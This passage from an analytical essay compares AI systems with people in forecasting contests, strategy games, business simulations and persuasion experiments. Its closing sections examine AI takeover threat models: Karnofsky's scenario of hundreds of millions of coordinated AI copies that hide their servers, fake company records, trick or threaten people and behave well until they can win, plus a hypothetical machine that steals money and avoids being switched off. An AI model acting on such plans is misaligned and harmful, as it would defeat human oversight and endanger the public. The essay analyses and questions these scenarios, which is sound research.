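Comparing the published index across dates can also be misleading. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus attributes the fall to harder questions being added to the pool.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. It argues in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the test compares improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that about eight superforecasters answered each question. Its clients usually get forecasts from at least 16, who work together and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

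The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but Tetlock's finding about teams supports this objection. Another feature of the test favours the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* observed that it compares a single AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. (This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models itself.)

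Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One "market" question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Its clients tend to ask about new political situations with little data. The company says it hasn't found language models to be as good as superforecasters on such questions, though it acknowledges its sample is small.

Its most serious charge is that systems copy market prices, which can get them a respectable score without any forecasting. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price with each market question. The older model GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

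### Trying to beat the market price

Dominus measured how much the market price helps ForecastBench's own test models on market questions. Without the price, they scored about 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50 per cent. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market price and none was reliably better. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the test is fair to both sides.

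The test is slightly stricter than it sounds because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. An entry that copied the older price would lose by about 0.008 on average, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than copying would have.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to a reliable win, and each would pass if it were the only entry tested. Dominus thinks it fair to test each one alone because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already come top on largely the same data.

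Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanation, had relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025 superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But if the true chance was 92 per cent, someone who said 100 would still look wiser than the market 92 per cent of the time. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence than one meeting.

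Market prices are hard to beat, but the profits of some AI traders on Kalshi suggest that they aren't the upper limit of forecasting performance. ForecastBench is poorly suited to finding that limit because about half its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, where differences in skill barely change the score. If an event's true probability is 3 per cent, a forecaster who says 3 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 5 per cent has an expected score of 0.0295.

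### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems. It picks ten professional forecasters ("Pros") for their records on the site, and they answer the same new questions as AI forecasting bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the rules for early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared the two teams' median forecasts (or average forecasts, for numerical questions).

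If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. For example, if the Pros gave it 60 per cent, the bots gave it about 49 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
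| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The Pros led the bots in all four comparisons up to mid-2025, and three of those leads were too large for luck to explain easily. By spring 2026 most of the gap had gone. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that neither the Pros' lead that summer nor the bots' improvement since spring was statistically significant.

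Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. But Metaculus's spring contest had only 99 shared questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could move someone several places in the ranking.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the Cup decided on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

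A Cup has only about fifty questions, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. It also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favors a bot that updates its forecasts reliably. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares bots' wins in these contests to exhibition matches. But the forecaster, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close.

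More evidence is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 snapshot. Good Judgment fears that the new round will have the same faults as the last one. The next Cup began on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Matching people and reaching the ceiling

A machine can match people, beat them or come close to the best possible forecast, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. The contests support the claim that machines match people, at least for yes-or-no and numerical questions that resolve within a few months. The Cup result is some evidence that machines beat people, but the more careful comparisons don't confirm it. We can't infer much from the scores about how close machines are to the best possible forecast, because if people and machines both have a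 Brier score of 0.08, the irreducible error could be 0.075 or 0.02.

Parity is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and AI would have to pass the human level on its way to the much higher one the AI Futures Project expects. If the bots' score stays near zero for several years while the underlying models keep improving, that would suggest a ceiling, but a climb to +20 would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to favour either view.

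Many systems may have ended up at about the same level because they share the same weaknesses, rather than because they hit the same barrier. In the spring contest, nine of the ten highest-ranked outside bots whose makers answered a survey used the same model, GPT-5.4. Telling the Future also lists flaws that are probably fixable. For instance, Preseen's agents can't read some web pages and are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

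The forecasts themselves can show that there is room to improve. Say one forecaster gives an event probability *a* and another gives *b*. The squared error of their average is the average of their two squared errors, minus

(*a* − *b*)²/4.

If two forecasters each have a Brier score of 0.08 and typically disagree by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.07. Each must therefore have missed something the other noticed. If both had the same information and had reached the same ceiling, their forecasts would match.

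In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so there was room to improve on the best single bot. The Pros did better than the bot team on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bot team won, it tended to win by more. The two teams seem to have made different mistakes, and a joint team might well have beaten both. But adding forecasters doesn't always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weak ones pulled the median away from the truth.

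### Faster and cheaper forecasts

Machines could change who uses forecasts even if they never become more accurate than people. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, whereas the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. If a good forecast improves a typical business decision by $100, it isn't worth buying at $10,000, but at $5 businesses could justify forecasting thousands of decisions.

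Speed can also improve accuracy, because old forecasts miss recent news. In Dominus's data, market prices from the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, and prices from ten days earlier had 0.0843. That 0.0076 difference is larger than the 0.0047 gap between Cassi's margin over the market and the superforecasters' margin. So on questions like these, a fast forecaster may beat a slightly better one who needs a week longer.

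Fast reading also lets a machine check things that people would have to guess. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Telling the Future suggests that human forecasters often use judgement in place of research that would take too long, and that this had led its author to overrate judgement.

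Developers can even make a bot repeat its education. They give it only the news from before some past event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and try again. A person who already knows the result can't do this honestly. (A language model may know it too, if its training data came from after the event, so these tests can flatter a bot.)

As forecasts become easier to produce, asking the right question may be the scarce skill. Good Judgment tried using AI to write forecasting questions and found that its questions relied on data nobody collects, or left unclear what would count as a "yes". A probability alone may not help a decision-maker much. A minister told that a strike is 70 per cent likely will want to know why, and what would make it less likely.

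### If we did this, what would happen?

That minister needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. They think AI systems still trail superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how they compare with an average clever person. A new test should give a better answer within months.

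A good conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose a country's economy is as likely to be weak as strong before an election, and who wins has no effect on it.

| Economy before the election | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 30% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy next year is about 49 per cent if the opposition wins and about 29 per cent if the government wins. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that the opposition damages the economy, because voters tend to choose the opposition when times are already bad.

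The remedy is to compare cases that were alike beforehand. Among weak economies, the chance is 60 per cent whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Ten such yes-or-no background conditions give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is far too many to ask of a person, though a machine could forecast them all at moderate expense. The comparison won't help if the ten conditions leave out the important one.

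Such forecasts are very hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened if the other side had won. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect. These experiments could show whether causal questions are much harder for a system than ordinary ones, though success in the game wouldn't prove that the system could answer causal questions about a real country.

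The gap between predicting an event and knowing how to change it matters more for power than small differences in forecasting scores. A trader can profit from predicting a recession without knowing how to prevent one, but a government that wants to prevent it has to know what effects its own choices would have. So far there is hardly any evidence about how well machines can predict those effects.

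### Forecasts that take years to check

Evidence about long horizons is just as thin. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most of the questions resolved so far had short horizons. The Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI on questions that span years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

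Waiting for the outcomes isn't a very good way to test long-range forecasts. Five-year forecasts that a system makes in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, when nobody will be using it. A model trained without any information about recent decades could be tested on them now, but its developers would have to make sure that the training data contained no later facts.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its later paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Forecasting skill and subject knowledge therefore seem to have helped about equally over three years. The questions people most wanted answered, about the rest of the century,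 can't be scored for decades.

### Underestimating AI

Forecasters have an unusually poor record on AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI made a claim about one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations.

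If an event given a 5 per cent chance happens, that is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since such events should happen one time in twenty. Several such misses are stronger evidence if the events are independent. If ten independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, at least five of them will happen only about once in 600 tries. But questions about AI aren't independent. If all ten depend on whether one new training method works, they could all happen together 10 per cent of the time, and the ten misses should then count as one.

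The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for what is new, which works when the world changes slowly. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, may have done better. But this kind of reasoning can also overestimate the pace of change. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted fast progress, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

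If the underestimates come from the method, they count against the view that human forecasters are near the limit, at least on this subject. Someone who had raised every estimate of AI progress would have beaten the human forecasters without knowing anything new. But the AI forecasters made the same mistake, and there is no easy way to correct it. The institute's experts said that a system told to assume AI will advance quickly just gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without working out what would follow from that assumption.

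## Strategy and persuasion against people who respond

Strategy is harder than forecasting AI progress because a strategist has opponents who want the plan to fail. They hide what they know and change their behaviour when they notice a pattern. Strategists also get little practice, since a president may face only one nuclear crisis, whereas a poker player sees thousands of similar hands.

Opponents can limit what skill achieves. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A child who tosses the coin instead of choosing will win half the games in the long run, however intelligent the other player is. If the child tries to be clever instead, they will probably fall into habits that a good opponent can exploit.

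In more complicated games, the safe way to play is too hard for most people to work out, so skill gives a bigger advantage. Skill also makes a big difference when the sides are nearly equal and the winner takes everything. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million.

### Poker and other simple contests

In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

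An edge of this size takes many hands to show. If luck typically moves the result of a hand by 15 big blinds either way (a rough guess), the better player will be ahead only about 54 per cent of the time after 100 hands, 84 per cent after 10,000, and over 99.9 per cent after 120,000.

The professionals couldn't have protected themselves by folding every hand, because that would have cost them 0.75 big blinds per hand, about five times what they lost by playing. They could have left the table at no cost, but a country under attack doesn't have that choice.

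Fast learning matters most in short contests. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people and language models in repeated play against simple computer opponents. The best models spotted the opponents' patterns sooner than people did, but people eventually won about as often. Suppose a player wins a third of rounds before spotting the pattern and 80 per cent afterwards. Someone who spots it after 10 rounds wins about 35 of the first 50, and someone who needs 50 rounds wins about 17. Over 1,000 rounds they win about 795 and 777, a difference of about 2 per cent.

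People beat language models in a 2026 tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide an army among several battlefields and win each one where they send the larger force. The best division depends on how everyone else divides theirs. According to *Not Yet* (2026), the most successful human entries put large forces on five battlefields and small ones on four, while the models favoured obvious numerical patterns. More elaborate reasoning helped only up to a point, perhaps because it prepares players for cleverer opponents than they actually face.

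### How Cicero combined planning with talk

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft. Seven players command the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at once. They need allies to make progress, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why Diplomacy is harder for a machine than poker. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle practise against itself until nobody can beat it on average. Self-play doesn't guarantee this in games with allies, even with unlimited computing power, because the program may learn habits that no human partner shares. One of the team's earlier programs was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several human players.

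Their solution, Meta's program Cicero, worked in four steps:

- It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
- It chose a move for itself, and a move it would like its partner to make.
- A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote a message to fit those planned moves.
- Filters removed messages that were nonsense or gave too much away.

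Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. To predict a player, it balanced what people usually do against what would pay best. It took the probability of a move *a* to be proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ* is how often people choose the move in that position, *Q* is its estimated value and *λ* is the weight on human habit. Suppose people choose a safe move 90 per cent of the time and a bold one 10 per cent, although the bold one is worth 0.2 more. If *λ* is 1, Cicero expects the bold move 12 per cent of the time. If *λ* is 0.1, it expects it 45 per cent of the time.

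Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know they were facing a machine. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. The games were fast, with five minutes for each round of negotiation.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy seems to have come mostly from its planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games and recorded players' intended moves before they talked. When people suggested a move to another person, they changed that person's plan 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero. In games between copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of talk added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), and the estimate was consistent with no gain. By comparison,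 playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Cicero was probably stronger than the human players, but by less than its 20 wins in 24 games suggest. Wongkamjan and colleagues take those wins as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. However, copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. With equal players, it would have won 20 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

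The players in these games knew that a machine was taking part, and about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. A foreign government might also lie more often to a negotiator it knows is a machine.

Human play had also left room for improvement in the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, as saying that a related program, Diplodocus, "really pushed the skill ceiling". Although Germany is traditionally a land power, Diplodocus played it mainly as a naval one.

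Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, so today's models could probably talk much better. More importantly, Cicero ignored how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Real diplomats deal with the same governments for decades and also answer to voters, parties and allies, none of which appear on the board.

### War games

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on the broad approach but differed considerably on particular actions. Because the crisis was fictional, nobody can say which group chose better.

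Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. So the better strategist in one scenario could easily lose in another, though each figure comes from only a handful of games.

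No model ever conceded or withdrew. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by each conceding something, which would not have counted as a win in these games. Payne had no human players for comparison, and his simulated leaders didn't have to hold a coalition together or get reluctant officials to carry out an order.

### Running a company

Simulated businesses last longer and involve more interacting factors. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 models and two experienced finance professionals managed a simulated company's finances. The company survived every time under the professionals, who scored $152.2 million. The best model scored $78.8 million, and the company survived to the end in only 16 per cent of the models' attempts. The best model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, which suggests the score depended on something other than general ability.

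In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents using newer models competed with one another by running the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee trade for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. No humans took part, so the result doesn't show how a human manager would have done.

Other simulations come closer to the long horizons that Barak and Edelman had in mind when they doubted that an AI chief executive would have an advantage. *CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a start-up for 500 days, and mistakes may show up only later, as lost customers and a damaged reputation. *CEO Arena* (2026) makes eight models compete with one another and with a chief executive that follows fixed rules, which is a useful opponent because a model that can't beat it hasn't shown strategic skill. Each line-up was also run three times with different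 random events, which a real board can't do with its company.

Real customers are harder to simulate. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. Models have improved a lot since then, but simulations tend to omit customers like these, who found a weakness and kept using it.

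### Ranking thirty ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and his colleagues Peterson and Wilde had models and people predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so nobody yet knew the results. The models and people read the same anonymous summaries, of about 500 words each.

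Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, taking three each. Three investors, who were business students or recent graduates with experience in finance or consulting, each ranked the whole list. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means a random one. The last column shows how much the forecaster's top five choices raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

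| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The model's lead over the best investor is large but not certain, with a *p*-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three young investors can't represent the best people in the business. Another model, GPT-5, wrote the summaries, which may have suited machines better than people. A second test, on 26 projects, included no people, and the models' correlations were slightly lower.

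The managers ranked most of the projects in nearly random order, yet their top five raised almost as much as the best possible five. One project raised about $482,000 of the $1.3 million total, so spotting a few big winners was worth far more than ranking the rest correctly. An investor could have done about as well following the managers as following many of the models.

The study is closer to forecasting than to strategy because it involved no opponent. The projects didn't change when someone ranked them, and no rival copied the winners. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing competition between firms and longer time horizons next.

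### How much leaders change

A leader's skill at strategy matters only if leaders affect outcomes. In a 2005 paper, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 cases in which a national leader died in office from natural causes or an accident. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, that would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

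The effect is large, but "better" here means only that growth was higher, so it covers honesty and restraint as well as intelligence. The effect was also strongest in autocracies, where few people can stop a leader from doing something very good or very foolish, and intelligence alone doesn't give an adviser that freedom.

Chief executives matter too. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish firms became less profitable when their chief executive spent time in hospital, and that the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. But having the best chief executive instead of a very good one may add little. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive in America with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 per cent. They inferred talent from pay and firm size, so the figure depends on the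 market judging talent correctly.

If they are right, the best human executives differ very little in skill. That is consistent with a low ceiling on skill, but also with a high ceiling that these executives, being similar people, all fall far below.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Leaders depend on persuasion, and the experiments on it are much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

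| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI systems' average.

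The machine lost its advantage when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Without that restriction, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as these results suggest, another tripling to 111 claims would add only about four more points, assuming people read them all.

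Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

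### Acting against one's own interest

These experiments test something milder than Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Participants lost nothing by changing a rating and could lose at most £1 by donating. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donations low-stakes.

So the prediction still stands, but it rested on the claim that trained people are already close to the limit. That claim now looks weaker, because in typed conversation there was clearly room to do better than debate champions.

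They might reply that the debaters lacked simple tools, which the prediction allows. The experiment disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type every word. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say roughly 240 words in the time it took to type 54. Talking by telephone or pasting in prepared paragraphs might therefore close much of the gap. But other researchers have found that political messages persuade only slightly better on video than in text.

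A more direct test would give people £50, tell them they will lose it if they reveal a password, and let machines and trained people try to get the password out of them. That would still be very different from persuading an official to betray a country, but it would at least give the persuader and the listener opposing interests.

### Better conversations or more of them

A machine can also gain influence by holding more conversations, even if none is better than a person's. At the canvassers' pay of £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. One with an AI system almost certainly costs far less. Suppose a campaign can afford either 10,000 conversations with canvassers or 500,000 with a machine. Based on the shifts of 7.3 points for canvassers and 12.9 for the machine, the machine's greater skill multiplies the immediate effect by 1.8, and the greater number of conversations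 multiplies it by 50.

The public can also counter the machine's advantage in number of conversations more easily than its advantage in skill, because people can ignore messages. Participants in these experiments received about £12 an hour. If only one voter in fifty agrees to talk to the machine, its 500,000 conversations shrink to 10,000, and its only remaining advantage is its greater skill.

Rivals can buy the same system. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might then pass to the companies that make the systems, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Even a small imbalance could matter in a close race. If 1 per cent of Florida's six million voters had talked to a machine in 2000, and one in a hundred of those had switched from Bush to Gore, Bush's lead would have shrunk by 1,200 votes, enough for him to lose the state.

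## Whether skill in one domain can make up for a ceiling in another

Skill in one domain can make up for a ceiling in another if the two skills are substitutes, because an agent can then rely on whichever has the steepest returns. For example, a campaign with ordinary arguments can still win an election if it has enough money to reach far more voters than its rival. But when skills are complements, the one with the flattest returns limits what the others can achieve, just as money can't help a candidate who missed the ballot deadline. Scarce inputs can limit what intelligence adds to output in a similar way.

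### Buying a missing skill

Suppose a machine is an excellent hacker and a poor engineer. It steals $2 million and hires engineers over the internet at $200 an hour. That buys 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. If it learns to steal twice as much, it can afford twice as much engineering without becoming a better engineer.

Stolen access can also replace a skill. A machine may be no better than a superforecaster at predicting a central bank's next decision from public sources, but it doesn't need to be if it can read the governor's emails.

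But great skill in one domain often makes up for only a small shortfall in another. In 2016 hackers ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank but got away with only $81 million, because banks stopped or reversed the rest. The thieves also needed accomplices in the Philippines to move the money through casinos. Some skills are hard to buy at any price. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks all failed.

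### Plans in which every step has to work

Barak and Edelman note that taking over the world might require setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building undetected laboratories. Suppose such a plan has a 30 per cent chance of staying secret, a 50 per cent chance of manufacturing what it needs and a 10 per cent chance of getting political cooperation. If the three are independent, the plan has a 1.5 per cent chance of working. Perfect engineering would double that to 3 per cent, and further engineering skill would add nothing. Adding perfect secrecy would raise it only to 10 per cent.

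An agent can often choose between plans, so skill in one domain can still partly make up for a ceiling in another. Suppose it can try ten plans, each with a 3 per cent chance of working, and survive every failure. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 26 per cent. But if each plan still has a 3 per cent chance and all ten need the same government to cooperate, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one works is just below 10 per cent. A low ceiling in one domain therefore matters most when every plan depends on that domain. For example, every plan of a machine acting against its owners requires that nobody switch it off.

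### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that machines could defeat humanity without superhuman skill in strategy or anything else. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AI systems can do roughly whatever a person can do from a computer, and that they work together against humans. He doesn't discuss why they might do so, only who would win.

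His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that advanced AI might need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on each one. They could also get around their lack of bodies by operating robots, or by paying, tricking or threatening people into helping them.

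Running many copies of a model can substitute for skill when the work splits into many parts, such as talking to voters or searching code for flaws. More copies don't shorten a year-long drug trial or remove irreducible error, and they tend to make the same mistakes.

So many copies would also be hard to hide. At the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, running 300 million copies at once would take about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, though better chips would reduce this. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, but expects the machines to find somewhere safe. Human allies might rent property for them, or the machines might fake a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing their normal work.

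Larger numbers also make secrecy harder. If each attempt to recruit a human ally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plot, 1,000 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of exposing it, and 5,000 attempts have over a 99 per cent chance. Karnofsky replies that scattered incidents wouldn't make the world give up AI, and that most of the machines would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as revolutionaries often do. His argument needs a huge population of machines that share an aim and wait for the right moment, but it doesn't need a brilliant strategist. He assumes this coordination without arguing for it, so his post supports a claim about what such a population could do, but not about how likely one is to exist.

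### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical cases of small groups that gained great power without overwhelming superiority, and he describes three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts.

| Commander | Own soldiers | Target | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500, later 1,000 | The Aztec empire | Local allies, smallpox |
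| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire | Civil war, an epidemic, Inca generals who joined him |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, good ships, support from Portugal |

In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses European conquests to argue that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process that starts small, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. He thinks the Europeans had somewhat better technology, and better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests.

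By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 99 per cent of his army was not Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall, cited in an essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2021), counts the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the empire among the myths of the conquest. That story leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators.

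Mikecz (2016) argues in *An Ethno-Spatial History of Conquest* that the conquest of Peru makes sense only as part of indigenous history, so asking how so few conquered so many is the wrong question. Pizarro arrived during a brutal civil war. Kyorlenski (2023) argues in *The Inca Civil War Rediscovered* that this war prepared the way for the invasion by killing many people, dividing the empire and weakening its claim to rule. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* attributes the conquest to a combination of technology, local alliances, disease and the civil war.

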